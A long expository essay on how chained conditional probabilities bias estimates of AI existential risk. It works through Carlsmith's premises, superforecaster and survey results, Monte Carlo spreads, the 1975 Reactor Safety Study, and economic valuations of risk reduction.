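Naming the parts of A brings to mind reasons that the general description didn't, so s(A) goes up even though A hasn't changed. Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it doesn't" has a support of 9, which gives a probability of 10%. If naming misuse, takeover and a slow loss of control gives each a support of 0.6, for a total of 1.8, the judged probability rises to 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9), or 17%, although the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

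None of these experiments tested a chain estimate. In the Linda experiment and the marble bets, people judged a combination as a whole instead of multiplying the probabilities of its parts. But together, the experiments suggest that a direct guess about a detailed story will often be too high, and that listing alternatives will often raise their total probability. Someone who has read about these errors may then overcorrect. Arbital warns that knowing about the conjunction fallacy can make a long chain of doubtful stages seem more convincing than it should.

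### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of how power works. An *existential catastrophe* in the report means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting projects, later put the same premises to superforecasters. Their median answers as of May 2023 stand beside his:

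| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
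| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith warned that he might not have updated enough on earlier premises, that extra premises might lower his answer, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also pointed out that a short argument can obscure how many conditions it depends on, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. Using low and high probabilities for every premise gave him a range of 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

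As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He acknowledged that he had tried to make his answers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Expecting AI to arrive earlier can't explain the whole increase, because even if the first premise were certain, the product would be only 7.9%. He must also have come to think that some later premises, or routes outside the argument, were more likely.

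Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from people with very different views, whom Carlsmith listed in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The philosopher Christian Tarsney's probabilities multiply to 3.5%, not far from Carlsmith's estimate. Nate Soares of MIRI arrived at 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad at 0.00002%, more than three million times lower than Soares's estimate.

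In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's three-premise version gives less than 5%. Both used three stages, so the number of stages can't explain the gap. They disagree about AI, and would still disagree if neither had multiplied probabilities. Soares did think his 77% was a bit too low, partly because he had answered quickly and hadn't properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy.

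A preference for middling probabilities can't explain Thorstad's result either, since six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, about 70,000 times his figure. His result comes mainly from giving a 0.1% chance to the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, and a 0.5% chance to the fifth, that trillion-dollar damage grows into a total loss of human power. The 0.5% applies to a world in which the third premise has turned out true and power-seeking AI has then done enormous damage. Someone who was so wrong about the third premise might want to be less sure about the fifth. Raising the fifth answer to 20% would make the product 40 times as large, though still under one in 100,000.

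### When answers rise and fall together

Reviewers who gave a high probability to one of Carlsmith's premises tended to give high probabilities to others as well. Those who thought safe AI would be hard to build were more likely to think its failures would end in takeover, and those who expected strong incentives to build AI were more likely to expect dangerous systems to be used. With only a dozen or so reviewers, the pattern might be partly due to chance. But we would expect it if broad beliefs, such as the belief that progress comes in sudden jumps or that companies follow incentives regardless of the harm, influenced several answers at once.

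Although this doesn't prove that any single reviewer conditioned badly, it matters to a reader who can't decide which reviewer to believe. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% to each of three premises, for a product of 73%, and another gives 10% to each, for a product of 0.1%. A reader who trusts them equally should average the two products, which gives about 36%. Averaging the reviewers' answers to each premise first gives 50% per premise and a product of only 12.5%. This is the same mistake as in the hard-and-easy example. If the first two premises come true, the reader should put more trust in the reviewer who gave 90%, and so expect the third to come true as well.

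Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that the superforecasters' overall answer of 1% is five times the product of their median answers to the premises. Medians can produce such a gap without anyone making a mistake, so the gap doesn't prove that stages bias people downwards. Suppose three forecasters answer two premises. The first gives 40% and 90%, the second 90% and 40%, and the third 40% and 40%. Their products are 36%, 36% and 16%, so the median product is 36%. But the median answer to each premise is 40%, and the product of those medians is only 16%.

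The same superforecasters also answered a question with fewer steps. They gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, though some of the difference from 1% must come from the extra 130 years.

Splitting a question into stages can bias the answer, but it also shows where people disagree. The superforecasters' first three answers multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They were more worried than he was that people would build dangerous AI, but much less worried about what it would then do. Part of the gap comes from a largely ethical question, whether a future without human control counts as a catastrophe. If the superforecasters had given that premise Carlsmith's 95%, the product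 of all their answers would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because few of their written arguments changed his mind and he had already expected many thoughtful people to disagree with him.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Long chains are also common in forecasts of when AI will arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten requirements:

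- suitable algorithms (60%);
- a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%);
- running costs below those of a human worker (16%);
- cheap, capable robots (60%);
- a huge increase in the supply of chips and power (46%);
- no derailment by regulation (70%), by delays that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) or by a severe depression (95%).

The product is 0.4%. They said that each figure was conditional on the earlier ones, and they had a reasonable case for using a long list. For example, replacing nearly all human work requires machines that can move things, and a forecast that considers only software would leave that out.

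But several of these requirements would probably be met for the same reasons. Better algorithms often need less computing power, so a world that has found them is more likely to have low running costs. The derailments also overlap with the earlier steps. If the chip factories and power stations already exist, no war has prevented their construction, so including a 70% chance of escaping such a war counts a danger that has already passed. The numbers make better sense if the earlier steps describe what would happen without interruptions, but then the estimator has to keep two versions of the future in mind at once.

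The ten answers have a geometric mean of 58%, so ten answers of 58% would give about the same product. If the mean were 80%, the product would be 11%, and if it were 90%, it would be 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate could therefore be too low by a factor of 25 or more even if they were only moderately too pessimistic at each step. The AI Impacts survey's 50% date for every task was 2042, which would make "under 1%" far too low, but its date for every occupation was 2098, so the survey doesn't settle the matter.

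### Five ways to escape

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a low estimate from the other side, by listing ways in which catastrophe might *not* happen. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. As Harms quotes him in a reply, he gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, there is a 70% chance that better methods will, then a 60% chance that people catch the AI misbehaving and shut it down, and finally a 20% chance that it can't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is

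0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had explicitly conditioned on the failure of the earlier stages. He also argued that the AI stages differed from Silver's, because once Trump had won three stages he would very likely win the rest, whereas misaligned AI doesn't make everyone's death nearly as likely. He added that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities their argument depends on.

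Harms agreed that reasoning in stages can be useful but thought that this was a bad case of it. His best objection is that the stages reuse the same reasons. Bentham's Bulldog expected ordinary training to work because developers can reward good behaviour and test an AI in many situations. He then gave much the same reasons for expecting better methods to work. But by that stage ordinary training has already failed, so any hope that depends on more of it should have shrunk. Harms would also count more routes to disaster, including a few rogue systems among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human influence. (Bentham's Bulldog had put the danger from misuse at 8%, separately from the 2.6%.)

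Harms had a different objection to the 60% chance of catching the AI in time. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join forces against it, win, and ban the technology more or less for good. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. Harms had just criticised this method, and it has the same weakness when used against an optimistic conclusion, because people who had just fought and beaten a dangerous AI would be more likely than usual to ban the technology.

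Even modest corrections change the result a good deal. If the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the estimate doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%. If the chance of catching the AI in time also falls from 60% to 33%, the estimate rises to 8.7%. Bentham's Bulldog could accept both changes and remain far from the near-certainty expressed in the book. Splitting the question into stages explains about a factor of three of the disagreement, and different beliefs about whether training works explain much of the rest.

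Harms suggested using only two stages, whether we build superintelligence and, if we do, whether it turns out fine. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 97% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI if somebody builds superintelligent agents. That claim is much bolder than any of his five answers seemed, and a reader can dispute it directly.

### Which way a safety estimate errs

Splitting an estimate into stages can make it too high as well as too low, because a chain for a safety project contains both steps towards disaster and steps towards rescue. A donor therefore can't treat the result as a cautious minimum. In the hard-and-easy example, the forgotten condition made the rescue look nearly three times as likely as it was.

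The effect of splitting also depends on which link in the running example is split. Suppose a donor divides Salamon's 0.8 for "AI would kill us without safeguards" into four steps. Four answers of 95% would keep it about the same, but the donor thinks 95% is overconfident and writes 85% each time. The link falls to 0.52, the final product falls from 7.7% to 5.0%, and AI looks less dangerous. Now suppose the donor keeps that link at 0.8 and instead splits the 0.4 for safeguards into three steps. Three answers of 74% would preserve it, but the donor writes 60% each time, so the link falls to 0.22. The final product falls to 4.1%, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 38% to 50%.

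Someone who argues that AI is safe will therefore tend to list everything a takeover requires, and someone who argues that it is deadly will tend to list everything safety requires. Both lists may be correct, but a calculation deserves suspicion if it divides one side into many steps and treats the other as one.

The simplest check is to write down a direct estimate of the total before building the chain, then compare the two. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters to make a similar comparison, reporting whether and in which direction their product differed from the answer they would have given directly. If a donor's direct estimate is 10% and the chain gives 1%, no rule determines which to believe. The direct estimate may be too high because the story is vivid, and the chain may be too low because the donor didn't update the later links on the earlier ones having come true. But the donor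 can look for the link responsible for the gap and work out what probability it would need for the chain to give 10%. The donor should lower the direct estimate if that probability seems absurd, and trust the chain less if they could easily have chosen it in the first place.

It also helps to imagine that the early stages have already happened and estimate the rest from there. In August, Silver could have asked what odds he would give Trump the morning after Trump won the fourth stage. An answer well above 25% would have meant that his 50% estimates for the last two stages were too low. For an AI estimate, the question might be "It is 2035, and AI systems have just done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while trying to gain power. What do I expect to happen next?" Writing a paragraph on how the world got there makes it easier to take the earlier stages seriously, because the writer has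 to explain why the warnings didn't work. That explanation should then affect the estimate for the next stage.

If one unknown fact affects several links, the estimator can build a separate chain for each possibility, as with clean and messy AI. In the opening example, the estimator would build one chain for a hard problem and one for an easy problem, then average the results. Two or three cases are usually enough. The estimator can treat a panel of experts the same way, by multiplying each person's answers together before combining the products.

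Finally, someone else should divide the question again without seeing the first version, preferably into fewer stages or starting from survival instead of catastrophe. Carlsmith's second version was a weak check because he wrote it himself and remembered the first. If two people with similar views about AI divide the question differently and their estimates differ by a factor of ten, the division is probably the cause. A smaller gap might only be random error in the probabilities of individual stages, rather than a bias that pushes them all in the same direction.

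## How uncertainty in each link carries through to the result

A donor who has conditioned every link correctly will still be unsure of the numbers. Suppose each of four links is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning the donor is 90% confident that the right value is between half and twice the estimate. (For an event that will happen once or never, the "right value" can mean the number the donor would settle on after studying the question thoroughly.) The product is usually uncertain by less than a factor of 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), because it is off by that much only if all four estimates are badly wrong in the same direction.

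### Errors add on a logarithmic scale

Logarithms turn the chain's multiplication into addition. If A, B, C and D are the links and P is their product, then

ln P = ln A + ln B + ln C + ln D.

The error in a link is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the right value. An estimate that is double the right value has an error of 0.69, and one that is half the right value has an error of −0.69. The error in ln P is the sum of the errors in the four links.

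If errors average zero, their variance is the average of their squares. For two links with errors e₁ and e₂,

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂.

When the errors are independent, the last term averages out to zero, so the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, however many links there are. Four equally uncertain links therefore have four times the variance of one link and, since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, twice the standard deviation. Doubling a distance on a logarithmic scale squares the factor, so if each link is uncertain by a factor of 2, the product is uncertain by a factor of 2² = 4. This assumes the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Salamon's 7.7% would then have a range of 1.9% to 31%.

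If the errors are fully shared, the last term isn't zero, so the standard deviations add and the factor is 2⁴ = 16. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 9.

Shared errors are common because the same beliefs influence several links. A donor who overestimates what AI will be able to do will probably overestimate both the chance that it arrives and the chance that it is dangerous. Errors can also cancel when they push the product in opposite directions. Someone who thinks safety is harder than it is will overestimate the chance of failure without safeguards and underestimate the chance that people succeed in creating them.

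A consistent bias is worse than random error because it doesn't cancel out across links. If all four of Salamon's links are 25% too high, the product is 1.25⁴ = 2.4 times too high, and the correct result is 3.1%, not 7.7%. Over ten links, the same bias would make the product more than nine times too high. No single link would look unreasonable, since a sensible person might estimate either 0.8 or 0.64.

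### Why a link of 0.8 cannot double

The rule about adding variances on a logarithmic scale suits small links, which can rise or fall by the same factor. A link of 0.8 can fall by half but rise by only a quarter, because doubling it would give a probability of 1.6. The shared-error factor of 16 has the same problem, since it would put the top of Salamon's range at 123%.

When a link's probability is high, it's easier to think in odds, because odds can take any positive value without the probability reaching 1. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If the donor is unsure of the odds by a factor of 2, they could be anywhere from 2 to 1 up to 8 to 1, so the probability ranges from 67% to 89%.

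Another choice is the beta distribution, which covers only the values between 0 and 1. Two numbers set its shape, and they act roughly like counts of past cases in which the link did and did not come true. A beta distribution with the numbers 8 and 2 has an average of 0.8 and a 90% range of 0.57 to 0.96. With 80 and 20, the average is the same but the range is much narrower. For a small link, such as one project's effect on the chance of success, a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale) is usually good enough if almost none of it lies above 1.

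### Finding the link that matters

Because independent variances add, each link has a definite share of the total. Suppose a donor is unsure of the first two links by 10%, of the chance that people manage safeguards by a factor of 1.5, and of the project's effect by a factor of 10. Squaring the logarithm of each factor gives a number proportional to its variance:

| Link | Uncertain by a factor of | Squared logarithm | Share of the spread |
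|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives | 1.1 | 0.009 | 0.2% |
| It would kill us without safeguards | 1.1 | 0.009 | 0.2% |
| People manage safeguards | 1.5 | 0.164 | 3% |
| The project's effect | 10 | 5.302 | 97% |

The product is uncertain by a factor of 10.4. If the donor learned the first three links exactly, that factor would fall only to 10. Narrowing the uncertainty in the project's effect to a factor of 3 would reduce the product's uncertainty to a factor of about 3.3.

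A 10% uncertainty about arrival is optimistic, given how widely the forecasts differ. But even if the donor were unsure of that link by a factor of 2, it would supply only 8% of the spread, and the project's effect would still supply 89%. People argue a great deal about when AI will arrive, while the number that dominates a donor's uncertainty is usually something like *r*, the share of risk removed by doubling the field's effort, which nobody has measured. (Whether a more precise figure would change the donor's decision is a separate matter.)

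### Monte Carlo simulation

The formula stops working when links are close to 1, have lopsided ranges or depend on each other in complicated ways. A computer can handle all of these with a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the spread of the product by random sampling:

1. Choose a distribution for each link.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values and record the product.
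4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the recorded products. The one in the middle is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves a 90% range.

If the links share a source of error, the program should draw a value for that source first. In each trial it could pick at random whether AI safety is a hard problem or an easy one, then draw every link from the distribution for that case. To see which link adds the most uncertainty, the estimator can fix each link in turn, rerun the simulation and see how much the range of results narrows.

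A small version can be done by hand. Suppose each of Salamon's links has only two possible values, equally likely, whose average is her estimate:

| Link | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| It would kill us without safeguards | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| People manage safeguards | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Current work makes the difference | 0.03 | 0.57 |

One trial might draw 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.57, which multiply to 7.2%. There are only sixteen combinations, so we can list them all instead of sampling. Their products run from 0.3% to 28%. Eight are 1.5% or less, and the other eight are 5.6% or more. The median is about 3.5%, the midpoint between 1.5% and 5.6%. The mean is 7.7%, the same figure Salamon got from her four point estimates.

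When the links vary independently, the mean of their product always equals the product of their means, however wide the ranges are. Simulating such a chain can show that the answer is very uncertain, but it can't by itself show that the average was too high.

Correlation between links changes the mean. If the high values for safeguards and current work always occur together, and so do the low values, the mean rises to 11.1%. If a high value for one always occurs with a low value for the other, the mean falls to 4.2%. The lower figure fits the view that safeguards are most likely to succeed when the problem is easy enough for others to solve.

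### Mean and median

The median in the small example is less than half the mean because a few large products pull the average up. The gap grows quickly with uncertainty. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. If the 90% range is a factor of 2 either way, the mean is 9% above the median. For a factor of 10 it is 2.7 times the median, and for a factor of 100 it is about 50 times. So a donor who writes down "0.1%, give or take a factor of 10" should decide which of the two the 0.1% is. If it is the median, the expected effect is 0.27%.

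The donor needs the mean to calculate expected value. Across sixteen worlds, one for each combination in the small example, current work would save about 1.2 worlds on average, which is sixteen times the mean. Sixteen times the median is less than 0.6. The median is the result the donor should regard as typical.

### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

In some problems the mean is misleading. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when reasonable estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as how many stars have planets and how often life appears on them. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude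 that we were alone in a large share of the results, even though the average number of civilisations was high.

The blogger Scott Alexander explained the point by imagining that God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but finding none would not be a paradox, because the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails.

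### Froolow's 1.6%

The health economist Froolow (2022) applied the same method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Froolow entered the essay in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if someone invents AGI. The fund had said an estimate as low as 3% would change its direction.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but took the invention of AGI for granted, dropped the 2070 deadline and left out disasters that people cause with AI on purpose. The average answers were:

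| Step, given the earlier ones | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe AI much harder to build than unsafe AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently takes power from nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
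| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow thought the takeover step explained almost all of the difference between the experts and the whole group. But a more exact calculation using logarithms attributes about 62% of the gap between the two groups' products to this step.

The simulation picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

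The explanation was that low answers reduce a product more than high answers can make up for. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. This is true, and it is why the median of a long chain tends to fall below the mean, but the mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. Froolow converted each result to odds, multiplied them together, approximated the 5,000th root and converted the answer back to a probability. Very low results strongly influence this kind of average. For results of 0.1% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 3%.

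The choice of average also explains part of the apparent fall from 18.7%. The averages in the survey table are also geometric means of odds. At a commenter's request, Froolow multiplied the ordinary means of the six answers instead and got 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the simulation. The figures differ because Froolow averaged the answers in different ways, not because the simulation showed that the average risk was lower than people thought.

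### Objections to the 1.6%

Several commenters objected that picking answers independently breaks the correlation between them, just as averaging reviewers' answers one premise at a time does. Froolow checked this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging across people:

| How the answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Picked independently | 9.65% | 1.6% |
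| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together nearly doubles the mean. Froolow called correlation the strongest argument against the method, but thought an error of perhaps 50% didn't matter much when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the claim that the results are widely spread, but a weaker defence of the 1.6% figure, which almost every respondent thought was too low when asked about the overall risk.

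A few extreme answers also had a large effect. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The claim that the risk is probably below 3% also didn't hold in Froolow's own checks. When Froolow used only the experts' answers, or adjusted answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35–40% of the results fell below 3%.

As with any staged estimate, the result also depends on which outcome is split into stages. If the survey had listed several things that must go right for humanity to survive, the same random mixing would have made survival look unlikely in most trials. Froolow accepted that other models needed testing, but the only one he had found was Carlsmith's, with numbers from Carlsmith and ten reviewers.

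The most important objection is that decisions should use the mean probability. With alien civilisations, we want to know whether their number is zero, but the product of an AI chain is already a probability. If there is an even chance that the right figure is 3% and an even chance that it is 33%, the chance of a catastrophe is 18%. One commenter showed the problem with using another average by describing a gamble whose chance of success is either 1% or 49%, with even odds. Success pays $80 and failure loses $20. The mean chance of success is 25%, so the gamble gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would wrongly imply an average loss of about $11.

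Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that funders should look at the whole distribution. The second point is persuasive. A house with an estimated 10% chance of burning down each year may really have either a 1% or a 50% chance, depending on who did the wiring, and the owner would act differently in each case. A funder might similarly want different plans for a world where AI is almost safe and one where it is extremely dangerous. But a donor who has to choose now, without knowing which world this is, should still use the mean.

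### The Reactor Safety Study

Nobody can yet check an estimate of AI catastrophe against results, but nuclear engineers made a similar calculation fifty years ago, and some results are now available. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the American nuclear regulator, recruited the engineering professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. No commercial power reactor in the country had ever melted down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned to combine the probabilities of component failures along the innumerable chains of events that could end in an accident.

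The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Rasmussen, took three years and about $4 million. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for a hundred reactors. The stated uncertainty was a factor of 5 either way, so the range for one reactor was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per year.

The commission then asked a group that included critics and defenders of the study to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the use of fault trees and event trees but couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that a factor of 5 was too narrow a range, but couldn't say by how much.

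Their best example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If failures are independent, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If instead all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, the figure is one in a million (10⁻⁶). Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

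√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The ordinary mean of the two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the lower bound was absurd, because rods in the same reactor can fail for the same reason. They also saw no grounds for placing the answer midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. When the theory is this uncertain, they preferred to give only bounds and carry them through every later stage of the calculation. Using the single figure of 10⁻⁹ left the millionfold disagreement between the two models out of the final range.

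By comparison, the shape of the distributions hardly mattered. Rasmussen's team fitted lognormal curves to nearly everything, including data that didn't look lognormal, but the reviewers thought this was unlikely to cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. They were more concerned about what the calculation left out. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range, even though one safety feature that many reactors lacked could change part of the risk tenfold. The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team concluded. Other errors made the risk look too high, since the team gave operators no credit for improvising during an emergency.

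Some evidence was already available from Germany, where testers had once found the emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system was out of order at any given moment was about 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times the study's estimate of the chance that the system would fail when needed.

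The industry's defenders disagreed with the study's critics about the risk but agreed that its uncertainty range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc. judged in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen accepted the criticism of the uncertainty. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the commission announced after the review that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

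### What the accidents showed

In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Lewis and colleagues had counted several hundred reactor-years of commercial experience by 1978. Over a round 500 reactor-years, the study's central estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt, and the top of its range implied about 12%. If the true rate had been ten times the central estimate, the chance would have been 22%. One accident is therefore decent evidence that the estimate was too low, but it can't establish the right rate. It fits even less well with the claim that the study had exaggerated the risk by a factor of 12.

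The study's account of how accidents happen proved more accurate than its total. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks, human error and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down were all important sources of risk, and the 1978 reviewers complained that the regulator had paid too little attention to this finding. All three occurred at Three Mile Island, where a disturbance shut the reactor down, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The team had also expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant, and this one caused no immediate deaths.

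The later disasters are less direct tests of the 1975 figure. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Soviet design that the study didn't cover. The reactors at Fukushima in 2011 were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types it did cover, but they stood on a Japanese coast exposed to tsunamis. Fukushima does show how badly an assumption of independence can fail. An earthquake cut off the main power, then the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, and three cores melted. An analyst who had multiplied the separate chances of those failures would have got a probability that was much too low.

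## Turning the chance of success into value per dollar

Suppose a donor works through the chain and concludes that a $1 million grant would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 10 million. To compare the grant with other uses of the money, the donor has to put a value on that reduction. The usual methods can give values that differ by a factor of a thousand, a larger gap than the one between most people's estimates of any single link.

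The simplest way to value the grant is to count the people alive today. With 8 billion of them, the grant saves 800 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. Salamon's rate was 800 lives per $100, ten thousand times better. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life, and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses that figure as a benchmark. At that price $1 million saves 200 lives, so the AI grant does four times as much good. Counting years of life narrows the gap a little, because bed nets mostly save small children. Thorstad puts the best global health work at about $100 per year of life. If the average person alive has 40 years left, the AI grant saves life at about $31 per year.

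An American regulator would use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. About 34 of the 800 lives are American, and at $10 million each they are worth $340 million, or 340 times the cost of the grant.

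Whether the grant looks worthwhile can depend on the unit. If the grant lowered the risk by only 1 in a billion, it would save 8 lives at $125,000 each, and bed nets would save 25 times as many lives per dollar. But the benefit to Americans would still be worth $3.4 million, so the grant would easily pass the regulator's test.

### Jones on what a country should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied the value of a statistical life to a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, the $100,000 is roughly 5–10% of income a year. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which by Jones's figures killed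 about 0.3% of the population.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the very low risk estimates of AI researcher Yann LeCun. But nobody can buy complete safety, so the sensible amount to spend depends on how much risk the money removes.

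Jones models this as a choice by one typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best amount is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this works out as

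s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million at $56,000 a year is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For a fuller answer, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that one year's GDP would remove half of *that*, lowering the risk to 0.75%. He gives the danger ten years to arrive and places no value on future generations. The best share is then 15.8% of GDP every year, and it changes a good deal with the assumptions:

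| Assumption | Share of GDP per year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, not 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| Spending is five times less effective | 0% | 1% |

More effective spending can lower the best share to spend, because the country needs less of it to do the job. The best share also drops to zero if spending is ineffective enough. With Jones's other baseline numbers, that point comes when spending a full year's GDP would remove about 15% of the removable risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

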